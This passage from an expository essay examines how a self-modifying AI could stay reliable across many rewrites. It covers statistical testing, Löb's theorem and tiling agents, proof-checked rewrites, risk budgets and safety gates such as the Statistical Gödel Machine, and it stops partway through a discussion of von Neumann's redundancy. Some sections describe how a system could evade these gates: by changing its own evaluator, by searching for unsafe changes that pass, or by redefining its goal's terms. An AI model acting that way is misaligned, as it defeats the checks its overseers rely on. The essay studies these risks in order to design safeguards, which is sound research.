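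Raising the confidence in a limit on risk takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the limit. Cutting the chance of a misleading clean record from 5% to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ requires only 77 times as many trials. In the argument over Yudkowsky's 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Steinhardt correctly pointed out that statistics can provide confidence that high without 10¹⁰⁰ samples, for example in the claim that two averages differ by at most 0.01. A few million samples can be enough for that claim if the quantities lie between 0 and 1. But near-perfect confidence that a risk is below 1% is not enough for a system whose risk must be below 10⁻⁸.

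Trials are also easy to miscount. A developer that asks a new model 300 million questions learns a lot about that model, but has run only one trial of the step that produced it. Each further trial requires training another model, so showing that fewer than 1% of model generations go wrong would take about 300 separately trained models, none of which went wrong.

If testers notice only one failure in ten, they need 3 billion clean trials instead of 300 million.

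Yudkowsky told the sceptics that if a thousand draws from the same barrel produced no failures, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. This matches Laplace's rule of succession, which gives one in 1,002 if every possible failure rate was equally likely at the start. The rule of three is more cautious and rules out only risks above three in 1,000. But Yudkowsky objected that a single real-world use after ten thousand simulations is not another draw from the same barrel.

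Fallenstein made the same objection about self-modification in the MIRI interview. An AI considering a rewrite at an early stage needs to know whether the rewrite will still lead to the intended results once the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system and beyond. Nobody can simulate that without the resources the AI will have by then, so there are no relevant trials for these rewrites, however many other tests the AI has passed.

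This objection to relying on repeated trials is strong when a system will outgrow every condition in which people could test it. It is weaker when people keep the system within tested conditions, because the trials then resemble later use. Steinhardt also noted that some statistical tests don't need independent trials from one fixed distribution. He thought that a problem with enough structure for strong proofs probably has structure that statistics could exploit too. But anyone who relies on plain repeated trials still needs the equivalent of 300 lifetimes of them.

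### Numbers from 2026

Anthropic, Scrivens and METR all published work on self-improving AI in 2026, but none reported a measured risk per step. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is relevant to N, the number of steps. If faster progress means twice as many model generations in a decade, each generation must carry about half the risk to keep the total the same.

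## Machine-checked proof and trust between successive versions

Repeated testing alone would take the equivalent of 300 lifetimes without a failure, so MIRI's researchers turned to formal proof as a way to be confident in a rewrite. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof.

### Why a long proof can be as reliable as a short one

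Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) says that a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. This is because a program can check the proof by applying the same few rules to every line. If the rules are sound and the program follows them correctly, it makes no mistakes however long the proof is. Yudkowsky agreed that people would miss errors in a proof that long. If a careful reader has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each line, the chance of at least one mistake in a thousand lines is 63%, by the same arithmetic as the water program's thousand rewrites.

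The same reasoning applies to a series of rewrites. Suppose the water program must attach to each rewrite a proof that the new version pursues the same goal. A thousand such proofs all rely on the same axioms, the same checker and the same written statement of the goal. Most of the remaining doubt is about these three things, which all the rewrites share, so another rewrite adds very little to it.

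A proof checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark put its size at 300 lines of Python, and compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. *Provably safe systems* (2023) adds that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. This gives proof checking an advantage over human reviewers, whom a clever enough system might fool. The advantage depends on the axioms being true and the checker having no bugs, and a clever system might find a bug before people do.

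Proof also suits rewrites better than it suits most other decisions. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent can't prove how its plans will turn out in the outside world, but can try again when one fails. When it changes its own code, it may have no second chance, and it might need to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophe. But code runs on a chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to be useful. Yudkowsky proposed something like proof only for certain rewrites at certain stages of development.

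### What a parent must prove about its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a very simple agent of this kind. It reasons in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves its goal, G, or changes nothing important.

Now let this agent, the parent, consider building a child that follows the same rule, with the same T and the same G. Write □φ for "T proves φ". By reading the child's code, the parent can establish, for every action *b*, that

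child takes *b* → □(*b* achieves G).

But to approve the child, it needs to know that

child takes *b* → *b* achieves G.

The parent needs the principle that if T proves *b* achieves G, then *b* does achieve G. Fallenstein remarked that this seems perfectly reasonable, since the people who gave T to the agent must have trusted T themselves.

The parent wouldn't need the principle if it could foresee each of the child's actions and prove for itself that each one is good. But a child that predictable wouldn't be much of an improvement. MIRI's *New report*, which introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses the name *Vingean principle* for the idea that an agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

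### How Löb's theorem blocks the inference

*Löb's theorem* applies to any formal system T that, like Peano arithmetic, is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable in T", then T proves φ. So T can prove that a statement is true if provable in T only when T can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
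2. If T proves L, it can also prove □L, because it can verify that the proof exists. L and □L together give φ. T can follow this argument, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "closing the valves to two districts keeps water at every tap". If T could prove that any proof of φ would be correct, it could prove φ outright. A system that could prove its proofs correct for every φ would prove everything, including contradictions, and an agent using it could justify any action. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, as the parent needed to do.

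One possible repair makes things worse by permitting every action. It lets the agent take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The repair is tempting because any chain of such proofs seems bound to end in an action that really is safe. But it follows from the definition that if T proves an action acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including closing the valves.

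### When provable trust runs out

A stronger system can guarantee that what a weaker one proves is true. Let T₁ be T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a child that reasons in T, because the axioms of T₁ include the missing principle.

But the child has a weaker system than its parent. If version 0 of the water program reasons in T₅, version 1 has to use T₄, and version 5 has only T. Version 5 can't approve another successor of the same kind, so the rewriting stops. Starting with an infinite index doesn't avoid this, because a system that trusts every Tₙ still has to give its child one particular Tₙ, which allows only finitely many further rewrites.

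Engineers could start from an enormous index, such as 10¹⁰⁰, and never reach the end in practice. But each version would still be able to prove less than its parent, which is an odd property for a self-improving system. Some of the lost theorems are about ordinary mathematics. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. Peano arithmetic can prove that the player wins against a hydra of any particular height, but needs the added axioms to prove this for all heights at once.

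Provable trust can run out without failure becoming more likely. If the axioms of T are true, so are those of T₁, T₂ and the rest, because the extra axioms only state that the systems below are correct. Every version in the countdown therefore acts on true theorems, and version 5 is no more likely than version 0 to cut off a district. In the reliability formula, ε stays at zero but N has an upper limit. The risk rises only if somebody ignores the limit, for example if the town installs version 6 without a proof because it wants a better program.

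### Two ways to avoid the countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways for each version to trust a successor without its system growing weaker, but these have strange side effects.

One approach uses an infinitely descending series of systems, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each trusts the next. The plain version fails because S₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in S₁ by raising every index by one. Since S₀ trusts S₁, it also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

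Under the repair, Sₙ trusts Sₙ₊₁ only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. A routine calculation can confirm this for any particular *n*, so each version can trust the next. But to trust itself, S₀ would have to prove the condition for every *n*. That would amount to proving ZF consistent, which arithmetic of this kind can't do.

The drawback is that S₀ proves something false, assuming that ZF is consistent. It can be shown within S₀ that the system would be inconsistent if the condition held for every *n*, so S₀ proves that the condition fails somewhere and ZF contains a contradiction. This could affect what an agent does. Suppose the water program closes a valve and sets it to reopen when a computer search finds a contradiction in ZF. The program could prove that the valve will reopen, but the valve would stay shut forever. A deadline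 would prevent this particular error, because S₀ is consistent and so cannot prove that the valve will reopen within a day if a finite calculation would show otherwise.

The other method, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol κ that stands for an unknown whole number, giving a system called Tκ. Its new axioms state that if κ is above zero and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps.

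The axioms are consistent however large κ is. They hold trivially when κ is 0. If they hold when κ is *n*, everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is *n*, and that is what the axioms require when κ is *n* + 1. An outside observer can therefore take κ to be larger than the number of rewrites that will ever happen. But the agent cannot prove that κ is above zero, so its approvals depend on a condition it can't confirm. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that had to act on it.

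Yudkowsky did not present either system as a design for a real AI. In *Tiling Agents* he compared the work to explaining how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which shows that one understands the game but is far from building a chess computer. A commenter objected that there were so many possible AI designs, perhaps ten billion with similar chances of being built, that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. This objection has held up fairly well, since today's leading systems are trained neural networks and don't choose their actions by searching for proofs.

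### Agents that work with probabilities

Most real decisions rest on uncertain evidence, and the 2013 paper offered only what its abstract called a "very crude" extension to that case. A valid proof stays valid whatever else an agent learns, so a small checker can accept or reject an argument suggested by an untrusted program. This arrangement is less reliable for probabilities, because new evidence can lower them. The untrusted program could supply only the evidence in favour of its proposal, and the overall estimate would then be wrong even if every item passed the check.

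Limited computing time was another open problem. An agent that can't examine every option can't guarantee that it will choose the best one, and Yudkowsky thought that accepting any good enough option was too weak a rule.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this in *Understanding Trust* by studying agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of their utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In the paper's main theorem, a self-modification is an action that fixes in advance how the agent will respond to one later observation.

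The theorem shows that, under several assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modification to its best ordinary action. The agent knows that it will choose its later response by the same rule it uses now, so it expects to gain nothing by fixing the response in advance. It doesn't need to know what the response will be, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

The most demanding assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the agent values the choice it will make at least as highly as the best choice available, without knowing which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

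The theorem also concerns an agent's motives for modifying itself, whereas ε includes accidental errors. Demski and colleagues note that their formalism assumes every self-modification works as intended. It therefore can't represent a rewrite that changes the agent's goals by mistake. They also doubt that an agent could ever learn how good a permanent change to itself was, because it would never see all the consequences.

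*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, relaxes the assumption about the value of future choices. It allows the agent's estimate of that value to fall short by a fixed amount, and proves that a self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most that amount. Errors in two other steps of the argument add to this limit. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, for instance, errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 would let a self-modification look better by at most 0.035.

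The errors add along the lines of a single proof about a single decision, and every later decision can bring new ones, so this doesn't prove that errors merely add up over many self-modifications. The follow-up also shows that, under further assumptions, the average error approaches zero as the agent learns. But a shrinking average doesn't guarantee a finite total. If the error at decision *t* were 1/√*t*, the average after a million decisions would be only 0.002, but the total would be about 2,000. These errors are amounts of expected utility, so they can't go directly into the formula for lifetime reliability.

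The new result still covers only self-modifications that change one response, and it assumes that both versions use the same system for assigning probabilities. The paper lists successors that use their own system as an open question, and any new model that a company trains from scratch is such a successor.

### Rewrites that carry their own proofs

Programmers can already require proofs for some self-modifications. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes a design in which a proposer suggests changes to a self-modifying system, and a small trusted gate admits a change only if it comes with suitable evidence. The proposer could be a language model, and nobody has to trust it because the gate checks the evidence.

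Amin built an example from a tower of interpreters. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and each level of the tower determines how the level below it runs. A program can therefore change the meaning of its own language while it is running. Older languages allowed such changes freely, which made it very hard to prove anything about programs written in them. In Amin's version, whoever proposes a change must prove that it is a *conservative extension*, which means roughly that programs that already worked still give the same results. The proof must be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

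One change that passed the gate gives meaning to expressions that begin with a number. The expression (2 3 4) now multiplies the numbers and returns 24, while (+ 1 2) still returns 3. The gate rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result, because there was no proof that old programs would be unaffected.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent this, because the gate checks each proof it receives and never has to accept in advance that all future proofs are correct. A system could keep changing itself this way indefinitely, as long as the checker stays in place. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker's logic, or to build a successor that acts on proofs nobody else will check. In Amin's tower, a program can change a gate's admission rules, but only through the gate one level up. Amin lists the logic of repeating this process among the open questions.

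A conservative extension preserves what the program did before, but that doesn't show that the new behaviour is what anyone wanted. The proof about (2 3 4) would still hold if the programmer had expected the numbers to be added.

### Proving a theorem and choosing what to prove

In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser doubted that formal verification could scale to a whole AI, because the computation becomes intractable and people have to spend many hours writing a correct specification, the formal statement of what the system is supposed to do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to prove theorems about all of their own parts. They would not tire of turning intuitions into long chains of dull intermediate results, and designers could build them so that their intuitions about code were easy to translate into proofs.

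AI has since made proofs about code much easier to find. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described tests in which AI tried to prove that programs supplied by people met their specifications. The success rate had reached 68% the year before, which Tegmark credited to progress in language models. If rewrites were about as hard to prove correct, requiring proofs would still block about a third of the correct ones. In 2026, Amin judged that machine checking was becoming practical at scale.

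Better tools for finding proofs don't remove Muehlhauser's other obstacle, which is that nobody has stated what an AI's goals should be as precisely as mathematicians state theorems. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to understand only the statement being proved, however long the proof is. Fermat's Last Theorem, a centuries-old claim about powers of whole numbers, takes a line or two to state, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before Andrew Wiles proved it. Tegmark's tests also started from a specification somebody had already written.

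The properties that can be proved may be modest. For an image-processing algorithm, Fallenstein suggested proving that it always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works correctly under assumptions that have held in a very large number of cases. Neither proof would show that the algorithm recognises a face. The assumptions also come from observation, so relying on them brings back the uncertainty that proof was supposed to remove.

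A proof can establish how a program behaves on an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real one. Fallenstein proposed handling such hardware faults separately, with error correction and probabilities. The risk can recur with every rewrite. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fault that altered the goals after the check, a billion rewrites would carry a total risk of about 0.1%.

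By contrast, valid proofs preserve a wrong specification exactly. Suppose the water program's builders had written its goal as high pressure at the pumping stations. Every rewrite could then carry a correct proof that it served this goal, and the two outlying districts would still lose their water. If the builders had defined the goal by household meter readings, the proof requirement would have stopped the second rewrite, because nobody can prove that pressure at the pumps puts water in every tap.

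Even a well-chosen specification can change meaning while its wording stays the same. A commenter on *Tiling Agents* proposed an AI with a goal in unchangeable code and a separate database of beliefs that it could revise, but noticed that the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, which can change. For the water program, "every household" might mean every address in a customer table. A later version could delete the outlying districts from the table and then correctly prove that every household has water.

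## Statistical tests that limit the total risk

Statistical methods do not need the formal statement of goals that proof requires. They allow some uncertainty at every step and are meant to limit the chance that anything goes wrong over the whole sequence of modifications.

### A risk score that does not rise on average

Steinhardt suggested such a method in 2013, in an online exchange with the tiling-agent researchers. Suppose each version has a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 once the system has failed, and that at each step, the expected next score is no higher than the current one. The scores then form a *supermartingale*, and the chance that the system ever fails is at most its starting score, even if it never stops rewriting itself. The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

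The proof uses a score that stops changing at the first failure. Its expected value after any number of steps is still at most the starting score. Histories that include a failure have a score of at least 1 and the others have a score of at least 0, so the expected score is at least the probability that the system has failed by then. That probability is therefore at most the starting score.

Suppose the water program starts with a score of 0.01, and each rewrite is equally likely to raise the score by half or cut it by half. The expected score stays the same. The fastest way to fail is twelve rises in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 4,096. With slower routes included, the total chance of failure over an endless series of rewrites is between 0.67% and 1%. A version with a score of 0.8 has an even chance of failing at its next rewrite, but the total stays low because very few sequences of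 rewrites reach such a high score. In the comment Muehlhauser quoted in his interview for MIRI, Steinhardt described a martingale as a process that "somehow manages to correlate all of its failures with each other".

Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem. The theorem applies only if the score behaves well, and it gives no method for building a system whose score does. Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests a rule for choosing actions. A designer could write a function that combines the risk to humanity with how much the system knows about the world and what people want. The system would then take only actions that don't raise this function's expected value, so it could accept a risk if it expected to learn something that lowered later risks. For example, the water program might take a slightly risky step to install more household meters because their readings would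 make later rewrites safer.

Another participant asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since every change of context breaks a guarantee based on testing. Steinhardt's rule lets a designer check one step at a time, which is easier than foreseeing the whole sequence, but it works only if the risk score is accurate. If the water program had based its score on pump pressure, the score would have stayed low while two districts lost their water.

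### Dividing a fixed total among the steps

A risk budget is simpler, and the main choice is how to divide it. Splitting a 1% budget equally over a million steps allows each step a risk of 10⁻⁸.

If nobody knows how many steps there will be, the shares have to shrink. One schedule gives step t a share of 0.06/(π²t²). These shares add up to exactly 1%, but step one million gets only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1/(t ln²(t + 1)), which shrink more slowly and still have a finite sum.

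| How to divide a 1% budget | Step 1 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000,000 | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | one million |
| 0.06/(π²t²) | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | endless |
| Sengupta's schedule | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | endless |

These shares can be affordable if they limit the chance that a test draws a false conclusion about an average. Suppose testers compare a candidate with the current version n times, and each comparison gives a gain between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average gain is above

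observed average − 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the observed average is 0.1, this bound is above zero once n exceeds 200 ln(1/δ). That is about 600 comparisons for a δ of 5%, 3,700 for 10⁻⁸, and 6,500 for 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The number of comparisons needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the share of the budget, because a gain of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many as a gain of 0.1.

The earlier calculation required 300 million trials to test whether a rewrite goes wrong less than once in 100 million times. Showing that a candidate is better on average is easier. A few thousand comparisons can do that with extreme confidence and still miss a rare catastrophe.

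### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Wu, Yin and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical test in their Statistical Gödel Machine (*SGM*, 2025). A proposer suggests a change, and an evaluation program runs the current version and the candidate under matched conditions. The system accepts the candidate only if there is strong enough evidence that its average gain is above zero. The required strength depends on the test's share of the risk budget.

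One of the tests is a series of imaginary bets on the candidate, and it uses the same theorem as Steinhardt's proposal. The test starts with one unit of money, and each bet stakes a fifth of the current total on one comparison. If each comparison is a simple win or loss, the total grows by 20% when the candidate wins and shrinks by 20% when it loses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the total isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A test with a 2.5% share of risk can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the total reaches 40, which takes at least 21 wins. Testers can look at the results after every comparison without weakening the guarantee.

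The 2025 version carried the money over from one proposal to the next, so strong evidence for a good early change could have helped a bad later one pass. A 2026 revision describes tests that reset the money to one for each proposal.

A quick screening round discards most proposals as unpromising, and the rest go on to a confirmation test with more data. Wu and colleagues count only confirmations against the risk budget, since screening never accepts anything. To test this rule, they added an artificial gain of four percentage points to proposals at the confirmation stage of an image-classification task. The rule accepted the first proposal that reached confirmation, while a schedule that reduced each test's share of the budget at every round, even those without a confirmation, accepted none.

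The early results on real proposals were weaker than they first appeared. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that one of ten changes to an image classifier had passed, with a gain of 5.51 percentage points. The revised paper gives a gain of 1.54 points when each run is compared with its proper partner, and attributes the larger figure to a different baseline. It also no longer counts two other reported successes, because the published bounds did not support them. The evidence for the gate was stronger on a larger set of images, where it rejected a change that had looked promising in screening. No proposal passed confirmation, and one scored 4.03 points below the current version.

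The revision adds a controlled test in which a program repeatedly changes its settings for computing integrals. When the program adopted every change that passed screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one harmful change. With the full gate, none did. The full gate needed about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%. But a gate that tested each change at a fixed 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also let through no harmful changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the full gate.

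In simulations of 40 rounds, the lifetime budget cut the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, because the fixed 5% test accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The budget also blocked useful changes. When improvements were small, the budgeted gate accepted 0.32 of them per run, compared with 1.30 for the fixed test. So the budget protected against an error that rarely did damage in these simulations. It would be much more useful where a single bad change is permanent and catastrophic, but no experiment in the paper tests such a case.

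The revision also trains an image classifier through two rounds of changes. The gate accepted the first, which improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points over 25,000 paired samples. It rejected the second, where only the candidate was right on 401 samples and only the current version was right on 405. These two decisions in one run show that the procedure works as software, but they give almost no evidence about its error rate over a million steps.

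### Why acceptances can run out

The shrinking budget may eventually stop a system from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if each test uses fresh evidence and the evidence per test is limited in a particular way. The limit is a number C, such that no set of results is more than C times as likely with a real improvement as with a useless change. If the gate accepts a useless change with probability at most δₜ, then it accepts a real improvement with probability at most Cδₜ. Adding this up over all steps gives

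expected number of acceptances ≤ C × total budget.

With probability 1, the system therefore accepts only finitely many changes, even if every proposal is an improvement.

Suppose each test consists of ten comparisons that the candidate either wins or loses. The largest possible C is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because a perfect candidate always wins all ten and a useless one does so once in 1,024 times on average. With a budget of 5%, the expected number of acceptances is at most about 51, even over an endless series of proposals. With 512 comparisons, the bound is 2⁵¹² × 0.05, which is too large to be a useful limit for practical systems.

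A gate can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence at later steps. In the Hoeffding example, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a fairly slow increase is enough if the gains stay the same size. But they can't stay the same size forever on a score capped at 100%, where a system can improve by ten points at most ten times. Smaller gains take many more comparisons to confirm.

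Cai, Zhang and colleagues (*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, 2026) calculate where improvement stops under one kind of gate. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. The gate requires a sufficient gain on tasks the agent used to fail and only a small change on tasks where it used to succeed, and it treats all of that permitted change as a possible loss. If it permits an average change of two points and measurement errors add up to three, it can't approve anything more once the agent succeeds at about 95% of its tasks. A second rule, which measures each candidate's losses on the old successes directly, can approve improvements beyond that point. As with the Statistical Gödel Machine, the error limits add up over the steps without assuming independence.

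### When the system can change its own test

The guarantee applies only to the score that the gate measures. Wu and colleagues say that budget accounting can't fix a badly specified objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator.

If the water program's gate had switched to pump pressure along with the program, it would have approved version 3 on excellent evidence, because pressure did rise. If the town's engineers had instead kept the gate outside the program and scored every candidate by household readings, the gate would have rejected version 3. But it could still have accepted version 2, which ran the pumps as well as version 1 at a lower cost. That acceptance would be correct by the gate's standard, even though the program's goal had changed.

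Test data can also become less reliable with reuse, even when the evaluator stays the same. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with agents that submit many proposals to one benchmark and learn from the results, so that later proposals may fit the benchmark's quirks. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only whether each proposal passed, and divides the error budget among all possible histories of decisions. Ten decisions can produce 1,024 histories, so most histories get a very small share of the budget. Wu and colleagues instead draw a new random sample from a fixed pool of images for each test, which keeps the calculation valid for that pool but not for images outside it.

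Sengupta extends the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate to agents whose own behaviour changes the tasks they face. The extended gate subtracts an allowance for this effect from the measured gain, but Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent also chooses which changes to propose. The gate may also refuse every change indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-engineering experiments because it took too long to run, so the results of those experiments don't show how well it works.

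Some researchers have relaxed the guarantee to let more improvements through. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) controls a rate of false acceptances across rounds, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of even one. Its method achieved higher final scores than the older kind of gate. The looser guarantee is sensible for tuning an agent's prompts but would be a poor choice for changes that might permanently alter a system's goals, since a 1% error rate over a million accepted changes means about 10,000 errors.

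### How many useful changes a cautious classifier accepts

Scrivens requires the sum of δₙ, the probability of accepting an unsafe proposal at step n, to be finite. A gate that rejects everything meets this condition but is useless. Scrivens therefore also requires the sum of TPRₙ, the true positive rate, to be infinite. TPRₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the proposal at step n if it is safe, so this second condition keeps the gate from ever ceasing to accept useful changes.

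Scrivens proves that these conditions conflict for a wide class of gates. The gates in question are classifiers, which measure some features of a proposal and accept or reject it on that basis, and safe and unsafe proposals must overlap in those features. Let L be the number of times more likely a given set of features is for a safe proposal than for an unsafe one. TPR is then the average of L over unsafe proposals, with L replaced by zero wherever the gate rejects. For any number α above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

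TPR ≤ C·δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and C = (E[L^α])^(1/α),

and E is an average over unsafe proposals. C is finite if L is very rarely huge.

Making δ smaller therefore also forces TPR down. If δₙ is 1/n², TPRₙ is at most C/n^(2β), and these terms have a finite sum whenever β is above one half. The same argument works for any δₙ that falls like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, provided C is finite for a large enough α. It does not work for schedules that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), the form of Sengupta's budget. With those schedules, the best classifier may be able to meet both conditions.

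For a limited number of steps, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier can achieve. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let s be the *separation*, the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With N steps and a total B for the δₙ, the maximum sum of the TPRₙ is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, this comes to about 87 useful acceptances. A verifier that never accepts an unsafe change, and accepts half of the safe ones, would make about 500,000.

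A budget of 1 is very loose. If every proposal were unsafe and the errors were independent, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. The formula gives much lower totals for a 1% budget, but these totals also depend heavily on the separation.

| Separation | Useful acceptances in a million steps, budget 1 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 2 | about 2,900 | about 150 |
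| 5 | about 600,000 | about 270,000 |

At a separation of 5, the classifier does better than the verifier with a budget of 1. So the advantage of verification in the example comes largely from the assumption that safe and unsafe changes look very similar.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) found separations between 0.059 and 0.091 on three simulated robots, close to the worst row of the table. Eighteen classifiers also failed on a 240-parameter neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. But the proposals were random changes to the network's parameters, and the classifiers mostly judged them by those parameters. A gate that runs the changed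 program and tests its behavior might separate safe changes from unsafe ones much better.

More evidence also increases the separation. Twenty-five independent measurements with a separation of 1 are as informative as one measurement with a separation of 5, because the separation grows with the square root of the number of measurements. Scrivens's result and the finite-acceptance result of Wu and colleagues depend on a similar cap on how much information the gate can get about each proposal. A gate that can keep testing a proposal until the result is clear does better, at least for faults that show up in tests.

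### What the verifier needs

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that has passed a thorough safety check. For the simulated robot, this check measures the margin m, the closest the robot comes to an obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If K is a limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters, any version whose parameters are within m/K of the checked version's will avoid every obstacle in those scenarios. Checking a new version then only requires measuring its distance from the checked one, which took 0.01 milliseconds in the experiment, compared with 410 milliseconds for running the scenarios.

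In one test the margin was 0.326 and K was 44.57, giving a radius of 0.0073. All 200 random versions inside that radius were safe, and the gate accepted all 500 proposals in a later run. However, those proposals were about thirty times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. Typical changes of the larger size would have been about 21 times the radius, and the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. The comparison of 87 acceptances with 500,000 ignores how much each one improves the system.

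To move further, the system has to repeat the full safety check at a new version and draw a new radius around it. This worked over ten rounds on a simulated robot arm. On a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, 42 such moves over 200 training steps produced no detected violations. But K was only estimated there, with a safety factor of five, because a proven limit was available only for networks with up to 17,408 parameters. If the estimate is too low, the gate can accept unsafe changes, and each new check is another chance for error.

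A verifier also misses any violation that its safety check overlooks, just as a proof doesn't catch errors in its specification. When Scrivens expanded the language model's check to 50 prompts, it caught 20 violations that a simpler check had missed.

### How often the proposals are unsafe

The real risk at a step also depends on the proposer. If a fraction u of proposals are unsafe, the risk is u × δ. In Scrivens's experiment with the small network, about 81% of the random changes were unsafe. A competent engineer or a well-aligned AI would presumably propose a far smaller share of unsafe changes.

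Suppose the share of unsafe proposals, u, is only one in 10,000. A gate with a δ of 10⁻⁴ then keeps the risk at 10⁻⁸ per step, or 1% over a million steps. At that setting and a separation of 1, the best classifier could accept about 3,300 useful changes, instead of the two in the table. A better proposer can therefore improve both safety and progress more than a stricter gate can, but by the rule of three, establishing that u is this low takes about 30,000 independently audited proposals, none of them unsafe.

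Multiplying u by δ also assumes that unsafe proposals aren't selected to pass the gate. A system with altered goals might search for changes that pass, and its unsafe proposals would then get through much more often than the average δ suggests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a general limit for proposers that can adapt to the gate. If program running time and the number of proposals are both unbounded, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The limit holds even if the gate is hidden from the proposer or decides partly at random. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can check every candidate and get every answer right, but only about the score it measures within that time.

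## Copying, voting and repair

Engineers dealt with small errors in long processes well before anyone worried about self-modifying AI. They usually accept that every part will sometimes fail, and use several copies of each so that the correct copies outvote a faulty one. This works so well for computer memory that some researchers expect similar methods to preserve an AI's goals.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

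The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out much of the theory in a series of lectures that he published in 1956. One of his examples was a memory that stores a single bit by sending it round a loop. If each pass flips the bit with probability ε, the chance that it is correct after s passes is

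½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

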